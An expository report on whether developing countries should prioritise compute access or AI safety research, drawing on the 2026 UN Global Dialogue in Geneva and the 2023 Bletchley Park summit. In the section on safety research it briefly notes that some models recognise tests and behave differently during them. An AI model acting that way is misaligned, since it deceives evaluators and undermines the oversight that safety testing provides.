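# Compute access and safety research as competing priorities for developing countries in AI governance

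## Computing power, safety research and the countries that have them

Governments disagree about what international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) should deliver first. Many developing countries ask for computing power, because without it they cannot build AI systems or keep much control over the ones they use. The United Kingdom built the first international AI summit, in 2023, around research on the dangers of the most advanced systems. The United States backed that focus, but both countries have since changed their stance.

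### Compute and three ways of getting it

"Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital trends, defines it as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale. When governments argue about compute, they usually use the word more narrowly, to mean specialised chips in data centres. Most important among these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once and have become the usual unit for counting compute.

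AI developers need compute first to train a model and then to run it. In training, the developer passes a huge amount of text, images or other data through the chips, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. This takes weeks or months and is very expensive; the World Bank cites an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Running the trained model, called inference, takes little compute for each answer but continues for as long as people use the model, and with enough users it may take more compute in total than training. A laboratory that wants to compete with OpenAI needs vastly more compute than a ministry that wants AI in its clinics, though both may say they lack it.

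There are three ways to get computing power, and owning the chips gives the most control. The owner decides what to train, keeps sensitive data at home and has first use of new hardware. Ownership also costs the most, because chips age fast and a data centre needs steady power, cooling and skilled staff. Almost no state can afford a frontier system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) calculated that if trends hold, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw nine gigawatts of power.

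Most organisations rent computing power instead of owning it. A cloud company runs the data centre and the customer pays by use. Renting is enough to train a small model, adapt an existing one or run tests, but it becomes expensive over long periods, and customers who have built on one provider's software find it hard to leave. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports. Lower-middle-income countries bought about 2% of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries' share rounds to zero.

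The third way is to use a finished model on somebody else's chips, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Most people in developing countries use AI this way. More than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Governments also make deals for this kind of access. El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, said in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI lets the country's public schools use its model free of charge as a personal tutor for each pupil. The government had also handed out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets. Ulloa said pupils in mountain areas with poor connections played solitaire on them until an arrangement with Starlink,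 Musk's satellite internet service, brought those areas online. El Salvador didn't need a data centre in the country for any of this, but it does need Musk's companies to keep supplying the services.

Models whose developers publish the weights, called "open-weight" models, fall between renting and using. Anyone with enough chips, owned or rented, can run and adapt such a model, the data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot take the model back. But the developer also cannot see or stop misuse, and users can remove the safeguards. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which 40 experts wrote in a personal capacity, describes this trade-off. This is one case where access and safety do conflict, because the features that attract a country afraid of losing its supplier also prevent the supplier from controlling how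 the model is used.

How much compute a country should own is disputed. The United Nations Panel wrote that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security. The World Bank stresses that compute trades easily across borders, and that a domestic data centre makes sense only with affordable energy and large local demand. The Panel was mainly concerned with political power and the Bank with cost, and a finance minister in a small country has to consider both.

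### What safety research needs

AI safety research is work to find, measure and reduce the harms that AI systems may cause, from biased decisions about individuals to the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. Much of it deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A large part of the practical work is evaluation, the structured testing of a model for dangerous abilities, errors or bias.

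Evaluators write tasks, run the model on them, usually many times, and score the results. In CyberGym, a test of hacking ability that the United Nations Panel describes, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) has to reproduce known security flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. When scores rise that fast, a test soon becomes less useful, because it can't separate a capable model from a more capable one once nearly every model passes. A model may also have seen the answers in its training data. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently during the test, which makes the results less reliable, and adding more questions won't fix this. The Panel recommends realistic working environments instead of quizzes, but notes that they cost more to build and that few organisations have paid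 for them.

Two other kinds of safety work use evidence other than test scores. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity for signs of problems such as dishonesty. Monitoring after release uses incident reports and usage data to track what a system does with real users.

Safety testing takes far less compute than training a frontier model, because the tester only has to run the model. It also requires access, which money does not always buy. Researchers need the developer's permission to look inside a closed model or see its usage data. According to the United Nations Panel, the companies that build frontier models also largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British and American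 institutes have run their own tests on frontier models, some before release, but under voluntary agreements with the developers. A country with a large computing cluster could examine open-weight models as deeply as it liked, but without such an agreement it would have only an ordinary customer's access to the leading closed models.

Countries that only use AI have their own reasons to want safety research. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages. A test team in London or San Francisco might never think to look for it. Finding it takes people who know the setting, some compute and a model to run, so here compute access and safety research are complementary.

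### Who has the chips and the models

When governments met in Geneva in July 2026, the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora opened a session with figures recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She said the United States held roughly 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%. American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Africa had attracted 3% of global data-centre investment in 2024. The computing and model figures match those in the United Nations Panel's report, published a few days earlier, but the Panel did not collect them itself.

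The cluster shares come from Pilz and colleagues, and *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, from the research group Epoch AI, dates them to May 2025. They were more than a year old when delegates heard them, in a field where companies add capacity every month. They also cover only known clusters, which the compilers find through news articles, press releases, web searches and developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* warns that the Chinese entries are anonymised and rounded and that national shares may change dramatically. The World Bank found that the United States had about half of total capacity on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2025. Owners enter that list by choice, and many company clusters never appear on it, so the 75% is probably the better guide for AI.

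Even if these estimates were far off, developing countries' share would probably still be small, because the 10% left over after the United States and China also has to cover Germany, Japan, France and every other rich country. Companies own most of the American share. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that, in the same data, industry's share of AI compute rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A government that wanted to share compute with poorer countries could license exports or pay for cloud time, but it doesn't own most of the machines.

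The model counts come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which also attributed 91% of the year's notable models to private firms. The United Nations Panel found even greater concentration further up the supply chain. Single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips.

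Africa's 3% comes from a different source, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, whose 2025 chapter *International investment in the digital economy* tracks cross-border investment. If the 3% counts only cross-border projects, it omits what American companies spend at home, and Africa's share of all spending would be even smaller. TechAfrica News (2026) reported a projection that the continent's data-centre capacity will triple while the world's quadruples, which would cut Africa's share by a quarter. Outside South Africa, only about a third of the capacity already built is live or fully fitted out. This lends some support to the World Bank's point about local demand, since data centres without customers or equipment don't add usable compute.

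The best available measure of computing power in the poorest countries is the capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space for other firms' servers. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of this capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. These are general-purpose centres, with capacity measured in megawatts, and the Bank calls its comparisons indicative because companies and governments are reluctant to disclose details. Low-income countries' share of AI chips alone is unlikely to be higher.

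### Who negotiates, and where

At the United Nations, developing countries negotiate through the Group of 77 and China (G77), a coalition that now has more than 130 members. It often refers to the "AI divide", the gap between countries that can develop, govern and benefit from AI and those that cannot, and to "capacity-building", which means help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country lacks.

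The talks run on two tracks. One is a series of summits whose host governments choose the guests: Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, New Delhi in February 2026 and Geneva in 2027. The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a regular scientific review, whose latest edition is Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The other track runs through the UN, where every member state has a seat. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and excluded military uses of AI from both remits. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the summits' review, co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is scheduled to meet again in New York in May 2027. Delegations from 163 countries came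 to the first session, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. This is a real change, because an earlier UNCTAD count, repeated by the Panel, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Attending does not give a country leverage, however, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

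"Global South" commonly refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which have very different means. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) prefer "Global Majority", which they define by economic marginalisation and race, but they also single out China as an exception in resources and India as a rising power. The coalition that speaks for countries without compute includes China in its name, although China has the second most compute in the world. Middle-income countries other than China and India together have 1% of the capacity on the TOP500 list and 48% of the world's people, according to the World Bank. Investment is also concentrated, with ten countries attracting nearly 80% of the more than $530 billion in new digital projects that foreign investors announced in developing countries between 2020 and 2024,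 according to UNCTAD.

Their aims also differ. Some governments want chips within their borders, while El Salvador has accepted a finished model from an American company. Chatham House describes a further choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, both of which have political drawbacks. In the Geneva session on bridging AI divides, a deputy minister from Lesotho named data as the main barrier, but said most people would name access to compute.

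## The case for compute as delegates made it in Geneva, July 2026

The Lesotho minister was speaking at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had adopted the resolution behind it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution listed seven topics, which the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, combined into four discussions, on opportunities, AI divides, safety and human rights.

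Delegates gave short statements, which the co-chairs later summarized, and did not negotiate a text. The Salvadoran co-chair said at a press briefing on the first day that the summary would help lay the foundations for the 2027 session (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The statements are good evidence of what governments want, but because nobody had to make concessions, they give little indication of what those governments would settle for. The United States, which has the most compute, also gave no reply. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as absent, or at most peripheral.

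António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the meeting with four priorities, with safety first and capacity third. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison.

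### What the consultation counted

Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helped run the Dialogue. This result can't show that poor countries want chips and rich ones want safety.

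One problem is that respondents did not have to choose between safety and capacity-building. The question, reproduced in the submission by the OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, offered seven themes and let each respondent select up to four. "First" presumably means the theme that most respondents in a group selected, and a government that selected capacity-building may well have selected safety too.

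Compute was not one of the seven options. The resolution's paragraph on capacity-building covers access to AI applications as well as "high-performance computing and related skills", so a government that chose this theme may have wanted a data centre, a training course or both. The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was just as broad and could cover loss of control over a frontier model or a chatbot that harms children. In its submission, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a civil society group, criticised the "narrow focus" on AI safety at earlier summits and said it wanted the Dialogue to address harms that people already experience, especially in the Global South.

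ITU's announcement also gave no percentages and did not divide governments by region or income, so it doesn't show whether North and South answered differently. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of the respondents who ticked safety were therefore probably in the Global South, though neither source breaks down respondents by both region and type.

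The consultation does show a difference between governments and everybody else. One possible reason is that governments have to run the schools and hospitals that would use AI, while civil society groups more often hear from the people it has harmed. But groups outside government also wanted money for capacity. CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations that work on digital rights, asked for dedicated UN funds for governments and civic groups in poorer countries. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) called for financing, a way to track it and a roadmap for training at national level.

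### What five governments asked for

The fullest record of the argument for compute is the United Nations transcript of the session on AI divides. Speech-recognition software produced it, and the UN warns that it is not an official record. The software wrote ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, in place of ICAIN, a research network. When delegates spoke Spanish or French, it generally recorded the interpreter's English. All quotations from the session are therefore approximate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official account of the Chinese ambassador's speech, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). Its opening agrees with the transcript, so the transcript probably gives the gist of the other speeches correctly too.

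Bangladesh's delegate made the most specific request. She said frontier AI needs enormous computing power, and asked for "concessional pathways" to compute, meaning easier terms than the market offers, for the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states). She also backed the proposed Global Fund for AI. She said infrastructure alone was not enough, and asked for small open-source models trained on Southern languages, local innovation hubs and seats in the bodies that set standards. Small models run on fewer chips, so using them would reduce how much compute Bangladesh needs to ask for.

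Algeria's minister of post and telecommunications said a country needs connectivity, trusted data governance, cybersecurity, skills, cloud capacity, research and access to computing before it can govern AI. Without these, he said, it would have to govern a technology it could not shape, and "it's not an inclusion, it's dependency". When the moderator asked for one concrete step by 2027, he proposed mixed public and private finance for lasting institutions, because he had seen too many projects that trained a small group, produced a report and ended. UN figures presented the next day give him some support. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across the UN system, and said tools and research products dominated while training was comparatively limited.

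Peru's delegate said many countries already share the values in international AI principles but lack the means to apply them. He wanted cooperation to provide infrastructure, tools, information and technical help as well as rules. He warned that if institutions stayed weak, open models would only turn a gap in access into a gap in use. He considered the lack of trained civil servants as urgent as the lack of infrastructure.

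The Philippine government's delegate blamed the AI divide on "unequal starting conditions", including computing capacity, data, expertise and financing, but her priority was people's skills, from digital literacy to retraining. A Filipina speaker from outside government called more strongly for compute. Her organisation, named in the transcript as Smart City, has trained over 400,000 people. She said local governments end up with AI-literate graduates and no budget to employ them, and that "no volume of training changes who owns the infrastructure AI runs on". She asked the UN to make access to compute and data a core part of capacity-building.

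Eugenio Vargas Garcia, Brazil's ambassador for technology and innovation, was the most cautious of the five. He said that mastering the "full AI stack", which covers every layer of the technology from chips and data centres to models and applications, "is not for everyone", and that maybe two countries could do it. He described digital sovereignty as "a continuous process of reducing dependencies", in which a country strengthens selected layers and buys from several suppliers. He also wanted the UN to connect the Dialogue with the summits that began at Bletchley Park, since the two had no link.

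Only Bangladesh proposed a way to get compute. The other four governments mentioned computing or infrastructure as one need among several. Uruguay read out the July statement of the Group of 77 (2026), which similarly lists computing capacity as one of eight gaps. None of the group's four proposals explicitly concerns compute, although one asks for money that could pay for infrastructure.

The coalition had been more direct in May. In its preparatory statement, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to computing resources and foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. It also objected to restrictions on the flow of technology. It said the few countries and companies that control AI were "mainly from the North", which is an odd description from a coalition that includes China. A long list of needs may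 simply be what more than 130 governments can agree on, since their needs range from electricity to data centres.

Delegates had only a few minutes each to speak and rarely separated their reasons for wanting compute. Their statements contain at least four arguments, some of which support the case for compute much better than others.

### Governing what a state cannot run

Algeria and Peru argued that a state cannot govern AI without the capacity to run or examine it. To make sensible rules for an AI system, officials must know how it behaves, and for that they need someone they trust to test it. Testing means running the model many times, which takes compute.

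The last step is true, but it gives only weak support for building a national data centre. Testing takes far less compute than training, so a government can usually rent what it needs. With closed models, the obstacle is getting the developer's permission to look inside, and a national data centre would not provide that.

Some rules don't depend on testing. At the press briefing, Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, recalled that India had objected to a feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that undressed women and girls in photographs. She said the company disabled the feature "within a very short time" when faced with a threat to its place in the Indian market. India didn't have to run the model to see the harm, and its population of more than a billion gave it leverage. Lesotho would have the same evidence but very little leverage, which is more a reason to negotiate as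 a group than to buy chips.

The argument is stronger for failures that nobody notices until someone looks for them, such as a medical model that gives worse advice in a local language. The South Centre, a research organisation run jointly by developing countries, listed the ability "to test, evaluate and verify AI systems" among the gaps to close, alongside compute, energy and finance, in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It also asked for developing countries to have a real part in setting safety approaches. So this argument supports putting trained evaluators and public institutions first, with a modest amount of compute that a government could rent.

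### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country that buys all its AI abroad can lose the service or have to accept whatever terms the supplier sets. Algeria's minister objected to this dependency in general. China's ambassador spoke of a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". UN agencies worry about dependency too. Katharina Frey, ICAIN's director, said it had recently offered UN agencies in Geneva help from its researchers and was "completely overrun". She said the offer was partly meant to help the agencies avoid relying on one large cloud company.

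This is the best argument for compute in particular, and for owning it rather than renting it, because a cloud company can cut off a customer. Open-weight models solve only part of the problem. In a joint statement, two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, pointed out that such models often depend on closed systems for hosting and distribution (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*).

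But owning a cluster doesn't end dependence either. Nearly all leading AI chips come from the same few firms, and a cluster ages within years. A government that buys one is no longer exposed to its cloud provider's decisions, but it will need those chip firms again when the hardware wears out. Whether the cluster is worth the price depends on what the government would run on it. Processing patient records that cannot leave the country may justify a small public cluster, but trying to match the leading American models probably would not.

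The Brazilian ambassador's reply leads to roughly this position, though he didn't say which layers a country should choose. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation in India, went further in the same panel. "Dependency is not the problem," she said, since every sector has it. She cares more about whether a country can manage it on its own terms. Oman's representative offered another way to spread the risk. His country is developing multi-gigawatt data-centre hubs and advertises its political neutrality to foreign customers. A small state could rent from both Oman and an American company without building anything, although the two suppliers would still need chips from the same makers.

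Botswana's minister was unhappy with this kind of advice. He said he had heard speakers tell developing countries to find partners and "figure it out", and he wanted the Dialogue to propose a fund. He has a point, because case-by-case bargaining suits Brazil, with its large market, better than it suits Botswana.

### Who decides which risks count

In the safety session on the second day, Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora argued that the countries and companies with the most compute have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which tests others accept, which languages those tests cover and which institutions may certify a system as safe. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. If she is right, even a country that cares only about safety has a reason to care who owns the compute.

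Her argument conflates control over compute with control over frontier models, which usually belong to the same companies. Developers design most tests of frontier models mainly because they control the models, and they would still control them if Costa Rica had a large cluster. But with compute, a Costa Rican university could test open-weight models in the regional Spanish, indigenous and Creole languages that she said must not stay outside global testing. Even there, compute may not be the scarcest input, because a testing team needs suitable texts and people who speak the language before more GPUs will help. A speaker for indigenous communities told the session on AI divides that only about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, and that developers can't simply scale down the methods that work for large languages.

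Bogantes Zamora didn't mention compute in her own proposals for the year ahead. She asked for shared terms, comparable risk classes, incident reports that countries can exchange and tests in many languages. All of this requires seats in the bodies that write the standards. An official of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards, said every country has an equal seat there, whatever the size of its AI industry. More than a third of the countries on the AI committee it runs with ISO, another standards body, are developing economies. That share is still low, since most of the world's countries are developing. An expert who has never worked with a large model may have an equal vote but much less to contribute, so some access to compute is still useful.

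Pakistan's minister wanted emerging economies "at the center of the design table" for models, datasets, compute access, evaluation benchmarks and safety regimes. On this view, a country needs a part in writing the tests as well as access to chips.

### The harm of going without

The Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and the South Centre used almost the same words. Their reasoning is that people suffer when a useful technology doesn't reach them. If AI can find a cancer early or warn a farmer of drought, a patient or farmer without it is worse off, even though no AI system has harmed them. Ethiopia's ambassador read the UN Scientific Panel's report as counting unequal access to AI's benefits among the greatest global risks, alongside misuse. A safety agenda that covers only the damage AI causes would leave out the harm from lack of access, and would make delay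 seem harmless.

The strength of this case depends on whether AI works where people need it. El Salvador's vice president said a telemedicine service that the government describes as AI-based had handled 1.6 million consultations in six months. The figure shows that people use the service, but not yet that it improves their health. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access is good in itself. They ask who profits from the spread of "a brittle and risky technology" and whether AI improves development projects at all. These are fair questions about any particular programme, but they don't establish that going without AI is harmless.

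Even where the benefits are real, they are a reason to fund whatever delivers them soonest, which is often not compute. El Salvador reached its patients by phone and laptop. In Lesotho the network covers everyone, according to its deputy minister, but only half the population has internet access and some people walk long distances to charge a phone. He expected compute to follow once a country had sorted out its data and skills, saying that "the demand will make compute available."

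Frey gave an example that suggests otherwise. Data Science Africa, a grassroots research network, was building AI weather forecasts for farmers but didn't have enough compute. ICAIN connected the network's researchers with Swiss supercomputing centres, and the project went ahead. The skill and the need were already there, and a public partner, not the market, supplied the computing power.

UNCTAD's acting head, Pedro Manuel Moreno, explained why the market might not respond. A data centre needs reliable power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules in the same place, and if one is missing, investors go elsewhere. He said the least developed and lower-middle-income countries attract only 10% of investment in strategic sectors such as AI, chips and clean energy, half their share in other industries. He expected the world to spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure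 in 2026 alone.

Guterres thought waiting would make the imbalance harder to undo. But chips improve quickly, so a country that waits can buy more computing for the same money. For a ministry that only wants to use AI, waiting may well be sensible. Waiting does more harm to a university whose best researchers will leave for places with better machines. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the Scientific Panel, told the session that Africa has to plan for researchers who move abroad and give them chances to do deep work at home.

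A shared facility would suit such researchers better than a national data centre in every country. According to Lean, the two civil society networks ask in their joint statement for a shared facility made up of distributed AI research centres and a central hub, open to researchers from developing countries. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* puts their membership at 45 and 26 organisations. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) includes this "global public compute" among five demands. Another is that countries share responsibility for AI but rich ones carry more of it, a principle familiar from climate talks.

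Lean reports that the same groups want a worldwide halt to the sale and use of AI that seriously endangers human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. They also want developers to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action before harm is fully proven. They evidently considered more compute for the South compatible with much stricter limits on how anyone may use it.

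### The oversight gap

Aneja named oversight when asked which divide gets too little attention. She said governments, funders and development agencies in the Global South push AI into public services but routinely underinvest in testing, purchasing standards, incident reports and continuous monitoring. She counted independent media and civil society as part of oversight because they make officials answer for what goes wrong.

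She then reversed the usual order of priorities, arguing that without oversight, AI systems harm people, those who see the harm trust AI less, and adoption slows. "The safety gap or the oversight gap is widening the innovation gap," she said. A government that puts off safety until it has caught up might therefore fall further behind.

She offered no figures, and her argument may not hold in every case. Citizens may never learn that an algorithm refused their application for benefits. Even if they do, they can't switch to another welfare office, so a ministry can go on using a bad system for years. Oversight is worth having in such cases because it protects people, whether or not it speeds up adoption. Her argument is much more plausible where users do have a choice, as with a health app.

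Aneja agreed with Algeria that a country needs domestic capacity, but she put evaluating AI systems ahead of acquiring compute. She proposed open, local evaluation tools that people without technical training can use, and support for research groups and professional bodies that outlast governments. This would compete with compute for money, but a small evaluation team costs so little next to a data centre that a government could pay for one by cutting its chip order slightly.

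Egypt's delegate made a similar argument about open models, and said countries should design safeguards and openness together rather than add safeguards after harm appears. Egypt has released Karnak, a national Arabic language model, as open source, and applies its national guidelines to tools built on it. Without local infrastructure or skills, he said, an open model "simply relocates the barrier from cost to capability".

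Governments may find oversight easier to accept as a skill to develop than as a limit on themselves. The Group of 77 endorsed transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, provided that countries get concrete support to carry them out. But its statement doesn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. Uruguay, which read the statement for the group, referred to human rights law when it spoke for itself, so the omission probably reflects what the whole coalition could accept. The scholars saw access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

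### The co-chairs' summary

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), sets out four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs found. The second lists computing power among persistent divides, along with infrastructure, connectivity, data, skills and institutions. The co-chairs called sustained investment and access to relevant technologies essential, but they named no sum, payer or deadline in these four points. The other areas are AI's promise and risks, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None is specifically about testing the most advanced models, although Guterres and most groups outside government had put safety first.

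In the first area, the co-chairs said AI's benefits depend on building "capacity, not access alone". Hardly anyone in Geneva would have objected. A speaker from a Bangladeshi organisation had told the session that "access without capacity creates dependency", and business groups had said in AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that technology alone was not enough, while also asking for wider access to compute. The co-chairs' phrase leaves open what a government should buy. If "access" means a subscription to somebody else's chatbot, "capacity" can include a data centre, as Algeria would like. But if "access" means the chips themselves, the co-chairs were telling governments to build the people and institutions that would use them, which is much closer to what Aneja asked for.

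## The Bletchley Park summit and the safety focus of the UK and United States

The series of summits that Brazil's ambassador wanted to connect with the Dialogue began at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had said the week before that his "ultimate goal" was an international approach in which AI systems "are safe before they are released", as Africanews (2023) reported. He sought and got a first international statement on the risks. His government had reportedly already dropped larger ideas, such as a new regulatory body, because few others were keen.

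The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In a speech at the American embassy in London, Harris warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, but she also discussed existing harms, such as an elderly man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She suggested that this was existential for him too. Sunak was mainly concerned with the most advanced models, so even in 2023 the two governments meant slightly different things by safety.

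### The case for putting frontier risk first

The summit's papers contain most of the reasoning for the focus on safety, which starts from the severity of the worst outcomes. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments present saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Cybersecurity and biotechnology especially concerned them. If a model can help someone design a pathogen or break widely used software, it hardly matters where the developer trained it, because pathogens and computer worms can spread to countries where almost nobody uses AI.

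Prevention also looked feasible because very few companies build such models, and governments can deal with a dozen developers even though they can't watch every user. Testing is most useful before release, because afterwards millions of people may already be using the model, and a developer cannot recall published weights. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants saw a "narrow window" for action, since they expected considerably more powerful models within a year.

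The hosts said little about the last step, which concerns poor countries. A ministry with old software, a small security team and no reserve fund takes longer to recover from an attack. In late 2026 hackers attacked Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions. Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Many of the poorest governments wouldn't have the staff for such a review. On this reasoning, stopping one dangerous AI release in California could, at no cost to Malawi, help the country more than a data centre would.

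The case is serious, and the steep rise in CyberGym scores has strengthened it since 2023, when much of the evidence for catastrophic harm was still speculative. But Malawi benefits only if the testers look for failures that matter there and pass on what they find. The argument is also about how Britain and the United States should use their influence over developers, so it doesn't help a Kenyan minister who has no such influence and has to divide a small budget. It also doesn't show that compute for poor countries should wait, since a rich government could pay for both.

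### What the Declaration offered developing countries

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. Twelve of the 28 belonged to the Group of 77 and China, so developing countries had a substantial presence. The poorest countries had little, as Rwanda was the only one of the 28 on the UN's list of least developed countries. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* pointed out that only those three countries represented Africa.

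In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments used firmer language about risk than about development. On frontier risk, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and their agenda covers shared science and national policies that include tools for safety testing. On development, they "welcome" approaches that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". They did not specify an amount of funding or assign responsibility for this work, and the declaration does not mention compute.

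The discussion was broader than the text. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked in her opening speech whether future generations would think governments had done enough to protect them and to ensure their access to AI's "huge upsides" (Donelan, in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). Participants noted that developing countries may lack the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects. According to the UK government's summary, some participants ranked access to data and compute among the most critical enablers of AI safety, though it doesn't name them. So someone argued at the first summit that safety depends on compute, nearly three years before Costa Rica's minister made a similar argument in Geneva. The hosts' list of more ambitious matters for later summits had eight items, and equity was last.

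### A smaller group for testing

On the second day, a smaller group agreed on a plan to test the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten company participants, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Until then, companies alone had decided whether their frontier models were safe, and the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from that arrangement.

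Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, was the only member of the Group of 77 in this smaller group. China, India, Brazil and the three African countries had signed the Declaration the day before but did not join. China had plenty of compute and its own advanced models, so a lack of compute can't fully explain these absences. The participants planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and presumably China lacked the aligned interests and Rwanda lacked the capabilities.

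The testing governments promised to share results with countries outside the group where a model would be in use, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also promised to consider helping developing countries build testing capabilities "as appropriate". These conditions left a government like Kenya's dependent on other countries' judgement about what it should know. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a pathogen is itself dangerous.

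### What ministers from developing countries said

The ministers on record accepted the need for safety but also raised other priorities. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, offered more dialogue on AI safety and said countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. He also called on countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available. The Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

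India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called AI "the next big opportunity" and wanted developers to be accountable for harm to users. He said he didn't understand the phrase "AI for good", because nobody should doubt that the future of technology must always be for the good (ThePrint). Nigeria's minister, Bosun Tijani, called AI a historic chance to spread "insights and intelligence for global development" and said AI development must be safe, ethical and inclusive.

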